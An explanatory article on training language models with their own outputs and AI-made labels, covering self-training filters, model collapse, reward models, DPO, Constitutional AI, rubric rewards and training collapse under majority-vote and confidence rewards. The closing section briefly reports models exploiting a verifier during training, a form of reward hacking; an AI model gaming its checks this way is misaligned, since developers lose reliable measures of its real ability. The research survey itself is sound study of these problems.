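Better filtering can't help much if the model produces no right answers to keep. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured this limit with Qwen3-8B. They trained copies of the model on three kinds of data: the model's own answers filtered with an answer key, as in STaR; its own answers filtered by majority vote; and correct answers from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model. The original model had solved 22 of 60 AIME problems at most five times each in 1,408 attempts. Training on the stronger model's answers clearly improved results on 8 to 11 of these 22 problems, depending on the run. Self-training did so on at most two, even with the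 answer key.

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems it could already solve. On 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, the STaR copy's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it lost 106 problems that the original model could usually solve. Without self-training, the model would appear to lose about eight by chance. Xu and colleagues chose these problems because they were near the model's limit, so losses on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. They also trained on only 256 problems in each of three rounds, far fewer than Lee and Liang used.

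This makes the developer's choice of questions as important as the filter. Questions the model sometimes gets right are worth including, but a stronger model, a document or a person must supply the answers to those it nearly always gets wrong.

### Model collapse and its remedies

An assistant that goes through many such updates is trained on more and more text generated by its earlier versions. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the danger of this. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the finding as follows: indiscriminate training on model output makes rare events disappear and narrows what the model does.

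Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's recipes uses an unusual grain, and its successor trains on 1,000 randomly chosen recipes from that model. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the grain. If the successor has no other source, it won't learn to use the grain, and later models can't learn it from their predecessors' recipes.

One remedy is to keep the original data in the training mix. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that collapse doesn't occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, but that replacing the old data with new synthetic data increases error. The survey notes that their analysis used simple linear regression and may not carry over to modern models. It also cites an analysis in which even a small, constant share of synthetic data did harm in the long run. Still,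 developers usually have the original data already, so keeping them is an easy precaution.

Old data can limit the damage but don't teach the model anything new, which a verifier can do. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that selecting synthetic data with a verifier is enough to prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the verifier is slightly wrong. In its mathematical model, each round of filtering and retraining moves the trained model closer to what the verifier treats as correct.

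Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's initial estimate is 6. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model's next four estimates will be 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7, and later ones will approach 11. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows back towards 1. The model ends up more accurate than it began, but stopping after the second round would have made it more accurate than continuing.

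Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in practice. They trained a small image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. Weaker verifiers brought smaller gains or eventual decline, and without any verifier the images became much worse. They also retrained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on its own news summaries. Filtering improved the summaries for several rounds before progress stopped. Without filtering, the scores fluctuated around their starting level for 15 rounds but did not collapse.

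A stricter verifier doesn't always help, either. Sheen and Zhou (2026) proved in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that even when a verifier measures errors perfectly, tightening the standard can make the retrained model worse. Fewer examples survive, and most of them may be ones the model already handled well. In their linear model, this trade-off appeared when training updated only some of the weights, as developers often do to save computing power. The trade-off resembles Lee and Liang's result in mathematics, where five repeats did worse than three when the model wrote only one answer per question.

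These theories of verification mostly assume a verifier with outside knowledge. Yi and colleagues, for example, scored the news summaries against human-written references. When a model checks its own answers, each round moves it towards its existing judgments. One round can still help if the model judges answers better than it writes them, as Lee and Liang found, but they didn't test whether the gains continue over repeated rounds.

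## Preference training with comparisons labelled by AI

Filtering throws away every answer that the verifier rejects. Preference training uses those answers too, by pairing each one with a better answer to the same prompt so that the model learns from the difference. It also works for requests with no single right answer, such as a letter of condolence, because a judge can still compare two versions.

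People used to make nearly all of the comparisons for preference training. Developers now get many of them from language models, which cost far less than human labellers but tend to make different mistakes.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce

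loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the lead into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the judge's actual choice.

Suppose an annotator prefers "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma", but the reward model scores Ramaphosa at 0 and Zuma at 1. These scores give the annotator's choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the scores, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus this probability, so it falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The gradient is therefore largest on pairs where the reward model strongly disagrees with the annotator, including any that the annotator labelled wrongly.

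Reward model training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect, as Lambert explains. The label on a pair therefore can't show whether either answer is good enough. If one answer wrongly names Zuma and the other wrongly names Thabo Mbeki, the reward model still learns to prefer one of them.

### The DPO loss in numbers

DPO uses the same loss. As in DRIFT, an answer's score depends on how far training has moved its probability *p* from the frozen copy's:

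score = β × log (*p* ÷ *p* of the frozen copy)

Every answer starts with a score of 0, and doubling its probability adds as much to the score as halving it subtracts. The constant β controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy. With a large β, a small change in probability gives the preferred answer a big lead and produces a low loss, so the model stays close to the copy.

In the invented example below, β is 0.5 and Ramaphosa is the better answer.

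| Model | Probability of "Ramaphosa" | Probability of "Zuma" | Lead in score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 20% | 60% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trained model A | 40% | 30% | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Trained model B | 10% | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.41 |

In model A, Ramaphosa's probability has doubled and Zuma's has halved. Their scores are 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and −0.35, a lead of 0.69. Model B has the same loss even though the right answer is half as likely as before, because Zuma's probability fell by more. The remaining 82.5% of the probability belongs to answers that nobody compared, and some of those may be worse than either name. According to Lambert, DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers, though nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

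Lambert also points out that DPO's preference pairs often come from an older or different model, so training may correct mistakes the current model doesn't make. Online versions of DPO avoid this by generating and labelling new pairs during training. Still, he considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

DPO's scores also depend more on wording than a separate reward model's do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs, starting from six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward models were usually better at ranking new answers, especially paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which were not in the training data, DPO's scores did as well or better. In their analysis, raising DPO's score for one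 answer can leave the score of another answer with the same meaning unchanged, or lower it. Training against the answer "Jacob Zuma" might therefore do little to discourage "Mr Zuma has led the country since 2009".

A model can also learn to rank answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the better route visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's DPO score was higher for the better route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never wrote a correct route itself. Developers should therefore test the model's written answers as well as its accuracy on pairs.

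### Constitutional AI

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels on harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced those labels with short written principles, which they called a constitution. They began with an assistant that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would often go along with harmful requests. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters. The method has six steps:

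1. The assistant answers a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticises its own answer in light of one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Here it might write that hacking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. The researchers ran steps 2 and 3 four times for each prompt.
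4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
5. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model reads both, along with a random principle, and gives a probability that each is the better one.
6. The researchers fit a reward model to these labels and use it for reinforcement learning.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels.

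Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections instead of giving stock refusals. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the assistants trained on human labels, though, because Bai and colleagues had collected those labels earlier, when they asked workers only for the more harmless answer, and workers often chose evasive ones. For the final test, they told the judges to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one. The researchers could make such a change to the AI labels by editing the principles, whereas changing the human labels would have meant buying a new set.

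With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies to harmful prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%, so they also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The reward model can match a 60% label by scoring the preferred reply 0.4 points above the other, so training does not push the scores further apart.

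### The first direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested AI labels against human labels for the same task under the same instructions, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on pairs from existing human datasets, once with the original labels and once with labels from the largest PaLM 2. People then compared the outputs of both trained models with those of a model that had received no preference training.

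| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat no preference training | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels beat no preference training | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |

AI labels and human labels worked equally well on both tasks. For harmful prompts, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% without either. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

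The largest model agreed with human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, which Lee and colleagues compare with the 73 to 77% agreement between people. However, they tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, which are presumably easier. The smallest model agreed with people on only 62.7%. Training evidently still works with many wrong labels, because people preferred summaries from the model trained on the smallest model's labels to those from the untrained model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the largest labeller.

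Lee and colleagues also trained models without a reward model, using the smallest PaLM 2 to score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the trained model's summaries to those it wrote before this training 74% of the time. For helpful conversation, where the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, they preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time. A model can therefore learn from its own judgements to give answers that people find more helpful. The test did not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

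### Written principles and rubrics in current training

AI labels have since become standard. An older edition of *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic, describes using the principles twice in training, first for critiques and revisions, then for AI feedback. Lambert, writing in November 2026, reports that Anthropic still uses the method and has updated the constitution. He adds that OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult written safety policies. An AI grader can also score a single trait. OpenAI used one to score sycophancy when it trained GPT-5.

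Some laboratories still pay people for preference data. NVIDIA, for example, has combined human preferences with AI feedback for several of its Nemotron models. Lambert says companies often see their human data as a major technical advantage, and that their best practices are less open than those in the research literature. He suggests starting with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

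The main change since late 2024 has been the use of rubrics as rewards. A rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain, whereas a general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" applies to every prompt. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric includes hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and looser principles, such as clear and engaging language.

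A language model usually writes the rubric, and a grader then checks each item separately. One prompt for science questions gives desirable items 1 to 5 points and common mistakes −1 or −2. For the question about South Africa's president, the rubric might be:

- Names Cyril Ramaphosa: 5 points.
- Says that he took office in 2018: 2 points.
- Describes Zuma as still in office: −2 points.

A simple reward divides the points earned by the 7 available. The bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" gets 0.71, and an answer that describes Zuma as the current president gets −0.29. The developer can see which item made an answer lose points, which a single score from a reward model doesn't show.

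Lambert reports meaningful gains from rubrics in scientific reasoning and factuality, but what the rubric's writer knows matters a great deal. The prompt for science questions includes a reference answer, so the rubric brings in outside information. Another prompt that Lambert prints supplies only the user's request. If a model with outdated knowledge writes that rubric, it may well give 5 points for naming Zuma, and the grader will then apply the mistake consistently.

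### Cheap labels and repeated errors

Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the cost of an AI preference at less than $0.01. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* would cost about $183,000 or more with human labellers and less than $1,830 with a model.

He also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are the opposite. Noise means errors that vary at random from one label to the next, and bias means errors that consistently go in the same direction.

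Suppose one answer in every pair is 1 point better than the other. A person's estimate of the gap is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. An AI judge's random error has a standard deviation of only 2 points, but the judge gives the longer answer an extra 1.5 points. The better answer is the longer one in half the pairs. The table shows how often each picks the better answer when the developer averages several estimates.

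| Estimates averaged | Person | AI, better answer longer | AI, better answer shorter | AI, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 89% | 40% | 65% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% | 11% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 1% | 50% |

Averaging 25 estimates divides the random error by five but leaves the 1.5 points untouched. With one label per pair the AI judge is more accurate than the person, so a small test of agreement would favour it. With many labels it simply picks the longer answer. Fitting a reward model to thousands of pairs has much the same effect as averaging, so the reward model learns the preference for length even if each pair has only one label. (Real annotators have biases too, and these don't average out either.)

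Repeating AI judgements has helped little. Lee and colleagues sampled several written rationales for each comparison and averaged the verdicts, which lowered agreement with people. Google researchers tested Gemma 3 4B on 60 logic puzzles with four different prompts. Taking the majority of three verdicts changed its accuracy by less than 2 points with each prompt.

To remove a bias, a developer has to change whatever causes it. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced their AI labellers, especially the small ones. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels a constant preference for the first position. Meta's engineers similarly dropped pairs whose answers differed too much in length.

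In Lee and colleagues' study, training on either human or AI labels made answers longer, but both trained models still beat the model without this training after a correction for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after that correction.

Lambert cites research showing that models prefer their own answers to those of other models. This could matter when a developer has the assistant compare its own answer with one from an expert or a stronger model, since the assistant may reject a correction it needs. The bias matters less when both answers come from the assistant, though it may still favour the one that fits its existing beliefs.

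### A model that labels its own pairs

The cheapest arrangement uses one model for everything. The Google-led study *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how close this comes to training with oracle labels. The model received only a set of problems, with no answers, tools or help from other models.

The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that both of them are knights. B can't be telling the truth, because A would then be a knight who lied. So B is a knave and A is a knight. Puzzles with more people are harder, and a program can check any solution exactly.

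For each puzzle, the model wrote 8 solutions and judged each one 16 times. With a vote threshold of 0.6, the researchers counted a solution as good if the model approved it at least 10 times and as bad if the model rejected it at least 10 times, and they discarded the rest. They then paired good solutions with bad ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. A higher threshold removes more doubtful labels but leaves fewer pairs. After one round of training, Gemma 3 4B reached 38.4% accuracy with a threshold of 0.5, 40.7% with 0.6 and 39.7% with 0.8.

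The next table shows the share of puzzles with two to eight people that Gemma 3 4B solved. "Easy" puzzles had two or three people and "harder" ones had four or five.

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own labels, easy puzzles | 40.7% |
| Oracle labels, easy puzzles | 46.6% |
| Own labels, three rounds on easy puzzles | 44.1% |
| Own labels on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 44.8% |
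| Oracle labels on easy puzzles, then own labels on harder ones | 48.0% |
| Own labels on easy puzzles, then oracle labels on harder ones | 53.3% |
| Oracle labels on both | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues contrast the model's own labels with the 53.3% from oracle labels, but that figure took two rounds of training. Like for like, one round gave 40.7% with the model's own labels and 46.6% with oracle labels. Two rounds gave 44.8% and 53.3%. In both cases the model's own labels produced about 62% of the gain. (This is slightly generous, because the table gives the best result among several thresholds.)

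The order of the labels mattered a lot. Starting with the model's own labels and finishing with oracle labels worked as well as using oracle labels throughout. The reverse order reached only 48.0%, and at two of the four thresholds the second round made the model slightly worse. Even on easy puzzles alone, a final oracle round raised accuracy from 40.7% to 53.2%. A developer with a limited number of reliable labels might save them for the last round, though this result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

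The model's own labels helped even though they were barely better than guessing. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. If every accepted solution is paired with every rejected one, and only pairs with exactly one right solution are counted, the model accepted the right solution in 754 pairs and the wrong one in 504. About 60% of these pairs therefore train the model to prefer the right solution, and random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 of the right solutions and 9 of the wrong ones.

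Training mostly made Gemma 3 4B more consistent. After three rounds with its own labels, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Xu and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained Qwen3-8B on its own filtered answers.

### Larger models and other tasks

The best result came from Gemma 3 12B. Qi and colleagues had it revise its rejected solutions for up to four rounds, using its own written feedback. Whenever it accepted a revision, they paired that revision with the solution it had just rejected. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% from one round with oracle labels. Without revisions, the model's own labels had raised accuracy to 51.1% at best.

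This is encouraging, but the two methods differed in more than their labels. The oracle method only sorted the model's first attempts, while the other also produced improved solutions. Oracle labels on revised solutions might well have done better than 53.6%.

Revision helped the 4-billion-parameter model less, bringing it to 42.2%, and didn't help the 1-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can usefully correct itself. Size isn't the only factor, however. Qwen2.5-7B went from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own labels, with or without revision, and to 30.6% with oracle labels. Its own labels gave it only about 16% of the gain from oracle labels, a far lower share than the smaller Gemma model achieved.

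Qi and colleagues also trained models on 20,000 general reasoning problems, many of which have no answer that a program can check.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| MATHHard (the hardest of these problems) | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
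| Knights and knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

No gain was larger than 2.9 points. Doubling the training set to 40,000 pairs brought little further improvement and lowered Gemma's scores on TabMWP and the puzzles.

Qi and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes on open-ended problems. That may be part of the explanation, but Gemma 3 4B judged competition maths much more accurately than the puzzles, with 81 to 89% of its verdicts right compared with 53 to 60%. It also had less to gain in maths, where it already solved most problems on the first attempt. In the puzzle training, the model also practised on the same kind of problem that the researchers later tested it on, an advantage that a deployed assistant rarely has.

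## Repeating the cycle, and why self-made rewards stop working

Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own labels for three rounds. Reinforcement learning can repeat this kind of cycle hundreds of times. If the model also supplies the reward, the cycle needs no outside labels and could in principle continue as long as the developer has questions.

In practice, accuracy usually rises for a while and then falls, even as the reward that the model gives itself keeps going up. This is training collapse. (Model collapse, the loss of variety over successive models, is a different problem. Training collapse can ruin one model in a single run.)

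### Agreement and confidence as rewards

The most common self-made reward is a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, often eight, and each answer gets

reward = 1 if it matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

Suppose five of eight answers name Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and three name Cyril Ramaphosa. Zuma becomes the pseudo-label, so the five answers get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The training program typically compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.625, and makes "Zuma" more likely and "Ramaphosa" less likely. Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers match, which is easy with numbers but hard with open-ended writing such as a letter of condolence.

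A confidence reward avoids this problem because it needs no final answer to compare. One version, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread over its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens with probabilities *p*,

self-certainty at one position = −(1 ÷ *V*) × the sum of log(*V* × *p*) over all tokens

and the reward is the average over all positions in the answer. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 0.12, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. A model that is sure of a wrong name scores as well as one that is equally sure of the right name.

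### How each update sharpens the model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where such rewards lead. Their derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. As in DPO, a constant β sets the size of the penalty. The model that best meets this goal multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Under majority voting, the winning answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0, so

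new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1 ÷ β)

where the odds are the probability of an answer divided by the probability of all the others. With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds by 2.72.

| Full updates | Odds of the majority answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 92% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 97% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that starts at 60% for Zuma ends up at 97% even if Zuma is wrong. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards.

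A real training step moves the model only part of the way. To check the prediction, they trained on four maths problems separately, with 1,024 answers in each vote. The majority answer's share rose in each of the first ten steps and reached at least 98.5% by step 50. On one problem it started at 12.7%, so the most common answer can become dominant even if it starts with less than half the votes.

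The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which is less certain with small groups. If the model names Zuma 60% of the time and Ramaphosa 40%, Ramaphosa wins about 29% of votes among eight answers (with ties settled at random). A few lucky early wins for Ramaphosa can therefore move training towards the right answer, but the model will become just as sure of Zuma if that name gets ahead.

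### What happened over longer training

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true labels on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four training settings across five self-made rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

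The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What went wrong | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually | The vote compares final answers, so it puts little pressure on wording |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually | It pushes probabilities up less aggressively than the rewards below |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short | Every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1 |
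| Low average entropy (two versions) | Answers became repetitive | Repeated text is easy to predict, which lowers average uncertainty |

The penalty for length can be very large. If each token has a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer gets a reward of 0.36 and a 200-token answer gets 0.000035. Scoring the average probability per token would probably remove this bias, but the entropy rewards already average over tokens and have a different problem.

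To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the entropy rewards. On 22 problems, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely. On the other three, the most likely answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Sharpening can still help with other problems. The researchers trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two problems outside the training set that it had previously got wrong. They suggest that sharpening helps on any problem where the model is already most confident in the right answer, even if it makes the model worse at the problem used for training.

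Models trained on small sets of problems also avoided collapse. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while those with 512 or more did not. Accuracy on competition problems rose even when the researchers picked 32 problems for which nearly every majority vote was wrong. He et al. think that a small set changes how the model handles those few problems without changing much else. Consistent with this, the run on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as the run on 32. Small sets may suit a developer adapting a model to one narrow task, but users ask an assistant about far more than 128 problems would cover.

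### Which models benefit

Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they tested different models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on maths and science. Majority voting brought lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science but collapsed after 500 steps. Training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting.

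Wrong labels alone can't explain this. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer, and the Qwen models still improved in maths and science. Those labels stayed fixed during training, whereas labels chosen by majority vote change as the model changes. A model can raise its score on the vote by giving the same answer every time.

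Llama models reached high rewards faster than the Qwen models but learned less. An LLM judge found that many of their correct maths answers didn't follow from the reasoning they had written, which suggests memorisation. Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning for 43,500 maths problems before starting reinforcement learning. This version did improve with majority voting, and improved more if it had also had extra maths pretraining. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning didn't help. However, the fix used outside information, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

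### Whether wrong votes add up

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why more problems can make collapse more likely. In a model that answers only yes-or-no questions, some weights affect a single question, while others affect all of them, such as those that set a general leaning towards "yes". With *N* questions, the weights for one question receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, but the weights for the general leaning receive signal from every question. If "yes" wins slightly more votes than "no", the leaning grows, and "yes" then wins even more votes.

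A leaning like this can grow only while the model is undecided. With three votes per question, that means a probability of "yes" between about 21% and 79%. Once the model is surer than that, a small shared push fades. The more questions there are, the longer each one takes to settle, and the more time the leaning has to take over. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

critical number ≈ log(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

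Here δ is the size of the first chance imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In one set of simulations the critical number was about 536. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80%. With more, the model gave every problem the same answer and accuracy fell to chance. (The closeness to He and colleagues' 512 means little, because Ding chose the value of λ.)

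Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to identify which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. A version designed to cancel any shared push never collapsed, but adding the push back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the network was tiny and had only two possible answers. Forecasts based on the network before training were right about 71% of the time, and most of the wrong ones predicted too little collapse.

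A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from always giving the same one, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it adopted another shared pattern. A developer who checks only for identical answers could therefore miss a collapse.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, reached a more hopeful result. They point out that each update sums contributions from hundreds of questions, so wrong votes do lasting harm only if they push the weights in a common direction. They computed one update from majority votes and another from true labels on the same answers, then measured the cosine between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the cosine was about 1 for all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

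A wrong vote had little effect even on its own question. At typical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question itself. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them.

The pattern of the errors mattered much more than their number. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing 20% of the true verdicts at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct cut it to 0.29. Reversing 31% by that rule cut it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

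Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 500 maths problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 23.7 points when they trained with majority votes and by 26.2 when they trained with true labels. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with true labels. Training with majority votes therefore captured most of the gain in consistency, but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the model's most common answer.

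These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Twenty steps is far fewer than the hundreds after which He and colleagues saw many collapses, and Ding's theory also depends on whether errors share a direction. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from different steps overlapped slightly, with an average cosine of 0.03, and accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. Over a long run, this overlap might grow into the kind of drift Ding describes, but nobody has measured it over that many steps.

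For a deployed assistant, the type of mistake probably matters most. Arithmetic mistakes differ from one question to the next and may well cancel out. But a model whose training data end in 2017 will be out of date about many presidents, prices and laws at once, and its votes will favour the old answer each time. Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions for the same reason.

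### Using confidence selectively

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a plain confidence reward can go wrong. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on self-certainty, its average self-certainty score rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one test example, a model repeatedly listed the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated that 284 ÷ 2 = 142. Its confidence was higher than that of the saved version with the highest validation accuracy.

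Their alternative tries to reward an answer only if its confidence is high throughout:

1. The program ranks the tokens in each answer by confidence and takes averages at ten levels, from the surest tokens to the least sure.
2. One answer beats another if it is more confident on at least eight of the ten levels.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question.
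4. The program leaves out answers that are too short to compare and skips any question whose answers all earn the same reward.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 maths and science tests.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Plain confidence, best checkpoint | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote, best checkpoint | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
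| Selective confidence, final checkpoint | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| True labels | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The selective method kept its gains much better than plain confidence did. It even beat true labels for both Qwen models, which is surprising because a confidence score only estimates what true labels provide directly. Training on true labels with the same filters would show how much of the gain came from the filters. It is also unclear how long the gains last, since He and colleagues' most stable run showed no visible problems for hundreds of steps before it failed.

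In this study, majority voting helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model for which Rahman and colleagues found no benefit. One reason for the difference may be that Lu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. They used true labels to select that checkpoint, although their majority-vote reward used none.

### Why external checks go further, and how models game them

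An external check uses the same arithmetic as a majority vote but can reward an answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose the model names Ramaphosa only 10% of the time, and a program checks its answers against an up-to-date list. With β = 1, three full updates raise the probability of "Ramaphosa" from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%. A majority vote would have pushed it towards zero. The check only helps if the model sometimes gives the right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

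He and colleagues add that an external check doesn't weaken as the model changes. A compiler, for example, applies the same rules to a strong model's code as to a weak one's. Their own experiment is less clear-cut, because the "external" verifier was the model itself, judging whether its arithmetic expressions reached a target number, which was much easier than finding the expressions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of the verdicts dipped around step 200 as training began to exploit the verifier, then recovered, and the models kept improving. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. An internal check can evidently keep working through repeated training on a task like this, though the smaller base model learned under only one of the two verification prompts they tried.

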